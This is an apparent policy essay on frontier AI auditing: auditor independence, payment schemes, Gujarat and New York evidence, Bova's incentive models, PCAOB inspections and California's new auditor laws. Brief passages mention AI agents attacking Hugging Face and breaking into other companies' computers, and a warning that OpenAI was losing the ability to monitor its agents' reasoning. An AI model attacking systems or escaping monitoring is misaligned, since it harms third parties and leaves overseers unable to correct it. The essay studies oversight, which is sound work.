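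Regulators could manage with fewer staff by leaving some audits to private firms. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internals and concern critical risks, and that private auditors conduct most governance and security audits under public supervision. Under this division, private auditors would look for skipped tests and the regulator would check their work. A regulator with a few competent investigators could probably verify that a test log is missing, but it would need much deeper expertise to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270.

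## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits often has a financial reason to leave a known violation out of its report, because a company that dislikes the report can hire someone else next year.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It discovers that the developer skipped a required test. If it reports the omission, it expects a 60 percent chance of losing the contract, which would cost it $3 million on average. If it says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance that someone else will expose the omission, and the scandal would cost the auditor $20 million, or $1 million on average. The auditor therefore expects to be $2 million better off if it stays silent. A reform could make reporting the better choice by preventing the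 developer from taking the contract away or by raising the chance of exposure above 15 percent.

An auditor who would rather not find a violation can accept a summary instead of asking for the test logs, and would rarely need to lie. Depending on the client for payment can therefore make auditors find fewer violations, as well as report fewer of those they find.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

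The closest test of whether better auditing changes the audited firm's behavior comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required annual audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. The Board could close a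 plant that broke the pollution limits.

The Board considered the audits too inaccurate for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but collecting and analyzing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, should have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably inventing some of their readings.

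The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit and randomly chose about half for a new system:

| | Ordinary plants | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat checks | None until the end of the experiment | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
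| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

Auditors in the new system knew that the colleges would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones. Half the repeat visits were within ten days of the audit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of ordinary plants without warning the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

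At ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of readings as just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. A reading just under the limit is easy to invent and unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

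Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings at ordinary plants falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this share by about 80 percent, but its auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

These results allow a rough estimate of auditor quality in DeAngelo's sense, the chance that an auditor both finds and reports a violation. At ordinary plants, 44 percent of readings truly exceeded the limit, but auditors reported only about 16 percent of readings as over it. They therefore found and reported about 35 percent of violations, compared with about 86 percent in the new system. Both estimates assume that auditors reported no false violations, and would be lower if they reported some.

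An improvement of that size would lower the penalty needed to deter a frontier developer with $100 million to gain from a violation. If the enforcer sanctioned half of all reported violations and never sanctioned a compliant developer, that penalty would fall from about $571 million to $233 million.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, auditing some plants that researchers had assigned to them and others that had hired them. These firms reported compliance less often at the assigned plants, by 18 percentage points over the two years. Their honesty evidently depended on who had hired them and who was checking. The comparison also rules out two other explanations for the difference, that the new system attracted better auditors or that higher pay gave them better equipment, since a firm could have used the same equipment at every plant.

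### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives this as a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

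The size of the effect depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the uncapped figure is correct, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The new system reduced pollution without clearly increasing compliance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, and that increase could have been due to chance. Most of the reduction came from plants so far above the limit that they could cut their pollution sharply and still exceed it.

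The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant exceeding the pollution limit by less than half, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. When they found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. An honest audit report therefore greatly increased the expected penalty for the dirtiest plants but barely changed it for the rest. Real firms facing real sanctions thus behaved as the compliance condition predicts. If frontier developers responded the same way, honest auditors would discourage violations that the enforcer was ready to punish severely, but might not deter a developer from shortening a three-week test to two weeks.

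### Which of the four changes mattered

Plants in the new system received all of its features together, so the experiment cannot separate the features' effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each feature alone, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no repeat checks, and could still win clients through a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the samples.

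Two observations suggest that particular features had separate effects. Reported pollution in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened at ordinary plants. Also, after the colleges made a surprise check at one of an audit firm's ordinary clients, the firm's reports on its other ordinary clients became more accurate, presumably because it now expected more checks. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused the changes.

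The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could fade, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor regulators can influence the choice, and the plants pay a fixed price.

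### Competition between lenient auditors

Competition usually encourages businesses to give customers what they want, and customers who bring a car in for an emissions test want it to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 private, state-licensed garages in New York State. Garages passed more cars with each additional competitor nearby, up to about the sixth. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

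The researchers did not retest the cars, so the evidence that garages cheated is less direct than in Gujarat. But differences between the cars do not easily explain the pattern. Garages became more lenient only where nearby garages could realistically take their customers, and the effect was larger for older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate. A mechanic can temporarily adjust such a car or test a cleaner one in its place. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

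The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by being lenient, and a satisfied customer might bring in repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. A fixed fee alone is therefore a weak safeguard when the client chooses the auditor. An AI auditor could have a similar motive to be lenient if it also sold the developer consulting or security services.

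The agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis are a more familiar example. Banks bundled loans into securities, paid an agency to rate them, and could go to another agency if they wanted a better rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team that monitored existing securities was more accurate than the team that handled the business of issuing ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

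More competition did not make these agencies more careful either. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Together, these findings support the idea that auditors are more lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them, even in a sector whose firms employed highly trained analysts and had much larger reputations to protect than the New York garages. The evidence is still observational, since none of the studies randomly changed who paid.

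### When a reputation for honesty pays

A few auditors in Gujarat seemed unbiased even when the plants hired them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares 17 audit firms whose readings at ordinary plants the colleges had checked. Fifteen reported less pollution than the colleges found, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm underreported by 1.5 standard deviations.

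An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy also earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, but with only 17 firms this could easily be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor were about 22 percent less likely to suffer a costly sanction, such as closure or the loss of their electricity. The head of the Board said it knew which auditors were good, and the researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired those auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide.

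A frontier developer could have the same reason to choose a demanding auditor. If it has run every required test, a favorable report from an auditor known for independence helps it more than one from an auditor known for leniency. A developer that has skipped a test would prefer the lenient auditor. Regulators could learn from this choice only if they could tell strict auditors from lenient ones and treated the two groups' clients differently. In Gujarat, the average report was still badly biased, so reputation alone did not make auditors report accurately.

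An auditor has less reason to worry about losing a client when it has many clients or few rivals. Duflo and colleagues think that concentrated audit markets probably give auditors better incentives, but add that in the United States even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliable without oversight. The market for frontier AI audits has few auditors and few developers. A developer that dismissed METR would have few comparable evaluators to turn to, but METR would also lose one of only a handful of possible subjects.

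### How AI evaluators depend on developers

AI evaluators negotiate their contracts with developers, and some are careful about what they say because they hope to be invited back. An evaluator that refused a fee would still depend on the developer for access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records on the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also gave METR free use of its models for that investigation, and it could have ended the work by withdrawing the records or the models. METR's findings nevertheless revealed the scale of the attack, so an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still report things that embarrass the developer. An investigation that the whole industry is watching is probably harder to cut short than a routine audit that few people know about.

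More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that addresses some of these problems, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They want companies to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff. These groups could check one another's work, and a developer would find it harder to silence them all. But if the developer still chose the groups, it could avoid any with a reputation for being strict.

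### The dismissals at OpenAI

The developer also controls which of its employees speak to the auditor. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job "because of the way I communicated with METR", but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he believed OpenAI was really firing him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking any. Both accounts appear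 in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

OpenAI says all three researchers mishandled sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says many of its researchers work productively with outside organizations. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organization.

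OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Mowshowitz observes that most commentators outside the company believed the researchers, but this mainly reflects how little they trusted OpenAI. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. It signed its new agreement with METR less than six weeks after he wrote this.

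A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee who reveals them without permission may deserve to be fired. But an employee who is unsure what they may disclose will probably tell an auditor less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this problem by agreeing with its auditors, in writing and in advance, on what employees may discuss. An auditor could also have the right to interview staff without their managers learning who said what.

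### A market of verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, wants governments to set standards for safety outcomes and license private organizations to verify AI systems. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, describes and criticizes the plan in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Developers could choose their verifier and, once certified, would have partial protection from liability. A verifier could lose its license if its clients failed to meet the standards. Competition among verifiers is supposed to make them find better ways of measuring safety.

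Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies, which the government had also certified. An agency that refused to give the highest rating lost business at once, while the consequences of a careless rating could take a decade to appear. A verifier's main sanction against a developer would be to withhold certification, which would cost the verifier income. Scholl also doubts that customers would insist on a demanding verifier. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own property could burn down, but someone buying access to an AI model would bear only a small part of the harm if it caused a catastrophe.

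Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that many evaluators have commercial relationships with the companies they might evaluate, and quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, as saying that pure independence is "nearly impossible" today. Fathom wants a code of conduct, shared standards and independent bodies to accredit the auditors. It notes that company auditing and product-safety testing developed such institutions over decades, often after a scandal or crisis, and argues that AI should not wait for one.

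Evidence from other sectors gives some support to each side. Gujarat's auditors were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licenses, and New York's garages were licensed too. Many in both places still gave clients the results they wanted. Accreditation therefore seems unlikely to be enough unless the accrediting body repeats some of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did. But the improvement in Gujarat shows that private auditors can report accurately when someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them.

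Scholl considers assigning auditors at random but objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. This is partly true, because an auditor with a better method could no longer use it to win clients. However, the Gujarat auditors competed on accuracy for higher pay even though they did not choose their clients. An assigning body could also give more work to auditors who had done well in repeat checks, so that auditors would compete to satisfy that body instead of the developers. This would encourage better methods only if the body could recognize them, which is harder with AI models than with wastewater.

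### A pooled fund

Developers could pay for audits without paying a particular auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. The paper estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company. The level 2 audits described earlier cost about $1 million each, so a single $10 million contribution would pay for ten.

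The fund would select and pay the assessors, and replace those who had worked with the same company for a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies would face sanctions for retaliating against them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has also suggested that companies and governments pool the money, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

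A voluntary fund would leave some of the pressure in place. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If two or three companies supplied most of the budget, they could threaten to stop contributing after a severe report, and the fund's managers might start avoiding severe assessors. A compulsory levy would prevent this, as would collecting several years' contributions in advance.

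A fund also can't remove every personal conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may own shares in an AI company where they used to work, or hope to work for a company they are assessing. In a field with so few employers, banning auditors from ever joining a developer would probably discourage good people from becoming auditors. A waiting period after each audit would restrict them less.

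### What would work with few developers and few auditors

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because it works as well with five companies as with 500. A government could charge each developer a fixed fee high enough to cover a thorough audit. The developer would also have to give up the choice of auditor, as the case of New York's garages shows.

Random assignment is harder because perhaps only two or three organizations would qualify for a particular audit. An auditor must understand the developer's systems, meet its security requirements and have specialists in the risk being audited. Choosing an auditor at random each year would waste much of what the previous one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs to spend time learning about a client, and three years might be reasonable for a frontier developer. Random selection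 is less important than preventing the developer from choosing its auditor or dismissing one for an unwelcome report, so a public body could instead match auditors to developers by expertise, if it was independent enough to resist lobbying by both.

Even then, with only five developers, an auditor would know that it might audit the same one again. It might soften its report to get easier access next time, even though its fee no longer depended on the result. A legal right to the necessary records would limit this pressure. Gujarat's auditors had less need of such a right because they could sample the pollution themselves from a pipe or boiler stack.

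Repeat checks would work well in some respects, because a developer can preserve test logs, approval forms and the exact version of a model, letting a second team examine the same evidence months later. In Gujarat, wastewater changes from day to day, so two honest auditors could get different readings. But the second team checking an AI developer would need the same security clearance and much of the same expertise, so it would probably come from one of the few rival auditors. Rivals might exaggerate each other's mistakes, or secretly agree not to report any. A public body with a small technical staff could check the simplest facts, such as whether a test log exists.

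Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because it requires many comparisons. In the second year in Gujarat, each audit firm in the new system handled about six plants. The firms visited each plant three times and measured about seven pollutants, and the colleges repeated one reading in five, which would have produced roughly 25 comparisons per firm. If frontier developers made 20 major releases a year and four auditors shared them equally, repeating one audit in five would give each auditor only one comparison a year, too few to tell whether an auditor was careless or unlucky. A fund could produce more comparisons by planting known omissions, as in the blind tests discussed earlier, but it would need the developers' cooperation.

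Copying all four features would not reproduce the credible threat of penalties that the plants in Gujarat faced. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off power or water at about 10 percent of the plants. When the auditors began to report honestly, the dirtiest plants had good reason to expect the Board to act. No state has yet fined a frontier developer under the new AI laws, so a developer that receives an honest but unfavorable audit report has much less reason to expect a sanction.

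## How pay, licensing and liability change an auditor's effort

Even an auditor that the developer neither chooses nor pays has to decide how much effort to put in. Hiring specialists and spending weeks reading test logs costs money, and an auditor on a fixed fee keeps whatever it does not spend. In Gujarat, repeat checks and bonuses for accuracy gave auditors a reason to do the work, but there are probably too few frontier audits for such bonuses. A government could instead change what it pays auditors for, inspect their work, revoke their licenses or fine them for what they miss. It could also give the auditing to insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a developer.

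### A model of auditors and developers in a race

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a government that wants good audits but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Its results come from equations and simulations, not data on real auditors.

Each auditor first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. In the main case, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, and a low-quality one catches nobody. Being high-quality costs the auditor one unit of profit, so without government money every auditor chooses low quality. Developers then see which kind of auditor they have, a plausible assumption because an auditor's first requests for documents would reveal a lot. They race each other to launch a new capability, and each developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, meaning safe only under a high-quality auditor.

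An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but risks a disaster that destroys its prize. The chance of avoiding disaster is *p*, so the risk is 1 − *p*. If two developers are both safe, each expects half the prize. If both are unsafe, the race ends *s* times sooner, and each expects *s* × *p* times as much per year as in the safe race. The pair therefore does better by being safe if *p* < 1/*s*, which means a risk above 0.33 when skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

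A developer deciding alone is harder to persuade, because the only unsafe developer in a race wins it outright. Suppose the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer expects half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer expects *s* × *p* of the prize against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. If we ignore the small cost of safety measures, the developer chooses safety only if *p* < 1/(3*s*), which means the risk must be above 0.78.

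The published paper has both inequalities reversed, which would mean society wants safety when disaster is unlikely. This seems to be a mistake, because according to the accompanying text, developers choose safety when the risk is high.

When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, society wants developers to be safe, but they choose not to be. A good auditor can change their choice. The next table applies the model's formulas to a risk of 0.6 and a prize worth 100 per unit of time. If the auditor catches a developer being unsafe, that developer must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

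| Developer's conduct | Rival's conduct | Return under a low-quality auditor | Return under a high-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 25 |

Under the low-quality auditor, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Under the high-quality auditor, it does better by being safe whatever its rival does. (The published payoff table leaves out the speed advantage when only one developer is unsafe. The figures here include it, because the threshold of 0.78 depends on it.)

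### Why paying for caught violations fails

One way to reward good auditors is to pay them for each unsafe developer they catch. The government pays only when an auditor catches one, and auditors with better tools should earn more. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) calls this payment a bounty, and the later published version of the paper calls it an adversarial incentive.

Suppose an auditor spends an extra $1 million on specialists, hoping to earn a $1.2 million bounty. The developer notices the specialists and runs every test. The auditor has done what the government wanted, but it loses $1 million because it caught nobody. The next year it lets the specialists go, and the developer starts skipping tests again. A larger bounty would not help, because the auditor still collects nothing when the developer complies.

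The alternative, which Bova calls a vigilant incentive, is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that fail to catch an unsafe developer. The table shows what each kind of auditor earns when the bounty or payment is 1.2 units.

| Developers' conduct | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
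| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

High-quality auditing is more profitable than low-quality auditing only in the bottom row under the vigilant incentive. That is also the only row in which the auditor's choice changes what developers do. A flat payment that the auditor always kept would raise earnings equally for high- and low-quality auditors, so low quality would remain more profitable.

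Bova and his coauthors simulated 50 auditors and 50 developers that tend to copy more successful peers. With bounties, in the middle range of risk, auditors settled on low quality and developers stayed unsafe. With vigilant payments, many auditors became high-quality and deterred unsafe conduct, but this didn't last. Some developers drifted into behaving safely whatever the auditor did. Low-quality auditors then earned more than high-quality ones, as in the table's top row, and once enough auditors had lowered their quality, unsafe developers could return.

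A mixture of the two incentives did worse than vigilant payments alone. The system still worked when bounties made up 10 percent of the money, but it collapsed at 20 percent. If auditors win future contracts mainly by exposing violations, those contracts act as bounties even if nobody calls them that. Bova also warns that bounties could tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations. That would raise qC, the chance that a compliant developer is sanctioned, and so weaken the developer's reason to comply.

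### How large the payment has to be

The size of the vigilant payment follows from comparing two auditors whose developers are safe only under high quality. Let rh and rl be the profits of the high-quality and low-quality auditors before any payment, g the payment, and pl the low-quality auditor's detection rate. The high-quality auditor misses nothing, because its developers behave, so it earns rh + g. The low-quality auditor's developers are unsafe, and it keeps the payment with probability pl², so it earns rl + g × pl². High quality pays better if:

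rh + g > rl + g × pl²

Collecting the terms in g on one side gives the condition:

g > (rl − rh) / (1 − pl²)

In the main case, high quality costs one unit of profit and the low-quality auditor detects nothing, so the payment must exceed 1. If the low-quality auditor detected half of all violations, it would sometimes keep its money, so the payment would have to exceed 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. The 0.25 is 0.5 squared, apparently because two developers are competing and the auditor has to catch both. If it had to catch only one, the payment would need to exceed 2.

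In the model, paying auditors more than the minimum makes more of them choose high quality. But it can also do harm, because auditors may keep looking for violations and slowing developers down when society would rather have the new capability sooner.

### The best detection rate and the best penalty

Welfare in the model is highest when high-quality auditors catch about 60 percent of unsafe developers. Higher catch rates reduce welfare because they also deter conduct that society prefers, an effect Bova calls over-regulation.

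This result depends heavily on what the model counts as good for society. Bova and his coauthors averaged over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and risks from 0 to 100 percent, treating every combination as equally likely. If we apply the condition *p* < 1/*s* to that range, society prefers developers to be unsafe in about 60 percent of cases. In the paper's illustration, language models carry a risk of around 50 percent and skipping safety makes developers four times as fast. Society would then want safety only if the risk exceeded 75 percent, so auditing would mostly bring over-regulation.

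Few people would accept a 50 percent chance of disaster in exchange for speed. That trade is worthwhile in the basic model because a disaster counts only as the loss of the developer's own prize, and harm to everyone else is ignored. When Bova and his coauthors added outside harm, for example equal to 20 percent of the benefit society gets from having new capabilities as soon as possible, auditing improved welfare much more. With large enough outside harm, over-regulation was no longer an important concern. The 60 percent figure is therefore not a sensible target for audits of biological-weapons risk. Bova and his coauthors advise encouraging as high a detection rate as possible, since high rates will be difficult to achieve with new technology.

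Their result on penalties is more widely useful. A lenient penalty is enough if auditors detect most violations, but the penalty must be harsher if they detect few. In the example with a risk of 0.6, the auditor must detect about 41 percent of violations to deter a developer facing a safe rival if a caught developer has to work at half speed, and about 18 percent if the government bars it from the race. If a caught developer only has to slow down to the speed of a safe one, even certain detection is not quite enough, because the developer has still saved the cost of the safety measures.

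Bova doubts that governments would bar a large company from its main market, noting that Microsoft kept operating in the same markets after its antitrust cases. He prefers the half-speed penalty, which a regulator might impose through extra security checks. He would still allow a shutdown for truly reckless conduct.

In the model, a government that audits developers directly, with the same detection rate as private auditors, eliminates unsafe conduct throughout the middle range of risk. Private auditors do not, but welfare is higher under them because they give up when auditing is unprofitable, whereas the government keeps catching and slowing developers even when society prefers speed. The welfare advantage of private auditors would presumably shrink as outside harm grew.

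The incentives also worked less well in a simulation with ten developers instead of 50, and there are probably fewer than ten frontier AI developers. Reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors for clients, which was the main reason New York's garages became lenient.

### Whether the government would learn what auditors missed

Taking money back from a careless auditor requires the government to discover what the auditor missed. The basic model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a missed violation with probability m. The low-quality auditor then keeps its payment more often, and the condition becomes:

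g > (rl − rh) / (m × (1 − pl²))

If high quality costs an auditor $1 million and the low-quality auditor detects nothing, the payment must exceed $1 million when the government always finds out, $2 million when it finds out half the time and $10 million when it finds out one time in ten. If it never finds out, no payment is large enough. If the government also wrongly took the money back from 2 percent of careful auditors, the $10 million figure would rise to $12.5 million.

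For a skipped test, m is likely to be low. A government that monitors AI incidents, as Bova recommends, would learn about models that break into other companies' computers, though perhaps months late, as Anthropic did. But a skipped biological-weapons test usually causes no incident. And when audits deter unsafe conduct, there are few incidents by which to judge the auditors. Bova suggests judging them by how well they spot smaller lapses, but cautions that this works only if the methods for finding small lapses overlap with those for finding serious ones.

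Repeating some audits would raise m without waiting for harm. If a public team repeated one audit in five and found 80 percent of what the first auditor had missed, m would be 0.16 and the payment would have to exceed $6.25 million, several times the estimated $1 million cost of the level 2 audits described earlier. Covering part of the cost of careful work directly, for example by supplying computing time or security-cleared staff, would reduce the payment needed because it narrows the profit gap between careful and careless auditors.

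### How public inspectors check accounting firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and sanctions firms that audit companies registered with the US securities regulator. The board replaced a system in which accountants reviewed one another's work.

*PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) describes how the inspections work. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It chooses which audits to examine partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm cannot influence the choice. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview its staff. The firm can respond to any apparent deficiency. If its response is unsatisfactory, the PCAOB states in its public report that the work did not sufficiently support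 the auditor's opinion.

Inspectors can therefore identify a careless audit without finding a false account. An inspector of AI audits could similarly check whether the auditor had requested the original test logs or accepted a summary. This would reveal carelessness even if the developer had run every test. It would help less against a developer that had forged its logs, since a careful auditor could be deceived too.

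Studies that Liu and Matsuno review found that inspections improved audit quality at both American and foreign firms. Lower-quality auditors left the market, and those that stayed had an incentive to fix deficiencies. Offices of large firms also improved after the PCAOB took action against another office of the same firm, and offices of small firms improved after action against a local competitor. When the PCAOB disciplined Deloitte, one of the four largest firms, Deloitte became less able to keep clients and its fees grew more slowly. At least some clients evidently preferred an auditor with a better record.

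This evidence is observational, and economists still disagree about whether the benefits of inspection justify its costs. Deficiency counts can't resolve this disagreement because they depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors. Liu and Matsuno express the chance of a reported deficiency as the probability that an audit is deficient multiplied by the probability that inspectors find and report the deficiency. If 40 percent of audits are deficient and inspectors report half of those, the reported rate is 20 percent. That rate would fall to 10 percent if only 20 percent of audits were deficient, or if inspectors reported only a quarter of the deficient audits.

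The PCAOB also examines firms with recent deficiencies more closely, so an auditor that works hard may avoid both a bad report this year and stricter inspections in later years. Liu and Matsuno have proposed a study to measure the two effects separately. A similar policy could suit AI, where a public body might have only a few inspectors. That body could inspect every auditor occasionally and concentrate on those with a poor record, as long as auditors with a clean record still expected some inspections.

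### Licensing and registration in California and Congress

California's two new laws contain many rules for AI auditors but no regular inspections. AB 1405, the registration law, includes these requirements, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

- An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee from the developer does not count as such an interest.
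- An auditor may not examine a system or process that it designed or ran for the developer.
- An individual may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, or work on an audit of matters for which they were responsible at the developer in the previous 12 months.
- The report must state what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access, as well as whether the developer followed its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit.
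- The auditor must keep the evidence for its findings for ten years.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets an individual start negotiating for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

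Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the law protects the auditor's own employees if they do. The Government Operations Agency may then investigate, and can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Because this system relies on complaints, it will probably uncover few careless audits. A developer that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The ten-year rule would at least give inspectors something to examine if the legislature later provided for inspections.

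SB 813, which creates the voluntary IVO designation, addresses pay more directly. According to the text in GovBuddy, an IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the developer, but no part of the fee may depend on the assessment's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report and seems to rule out a bounty in the developer's contract. It is less clear whether a contract could make the auditor return its fee after missing a violation. Such a term depends on whether the result was correct, but in practice only a favorable result could trigger it.

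The agency will be able to suspend or terminate an IVO's designation for reasons including poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. An IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to include its findings about developers. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analyzed, would have created a separate state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law leaves the work to an agency with many other responsibilities.

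The threat of losing a designation is a kind of vigilant incentive, and its strength depends on how much the designation is worth to the auditor. No developer in California has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), so the designation may bring in little business. If it added only $200,000 a year to an auditor's profit, the risk of losing it would give the auditor little reason to spend $1 million on careful work.

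The expert panel Newsom convened has recommended changes that would make the designation more valuable. It wants the state to require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, Random Lengths News reported. The panel also wants the state to license IVOs, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to developers itself, according to CalMatters. An auditor that needed a license to work would have much more to lose. But if only three organizations could audit a frontier developer, the state might hesitate to revoke any of their licenses.

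The panel would also fund a public computing program through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it would be higher for a thorough audit than for a cursory one. A flat charge per developer would raise the money without discouraging thorough audits.

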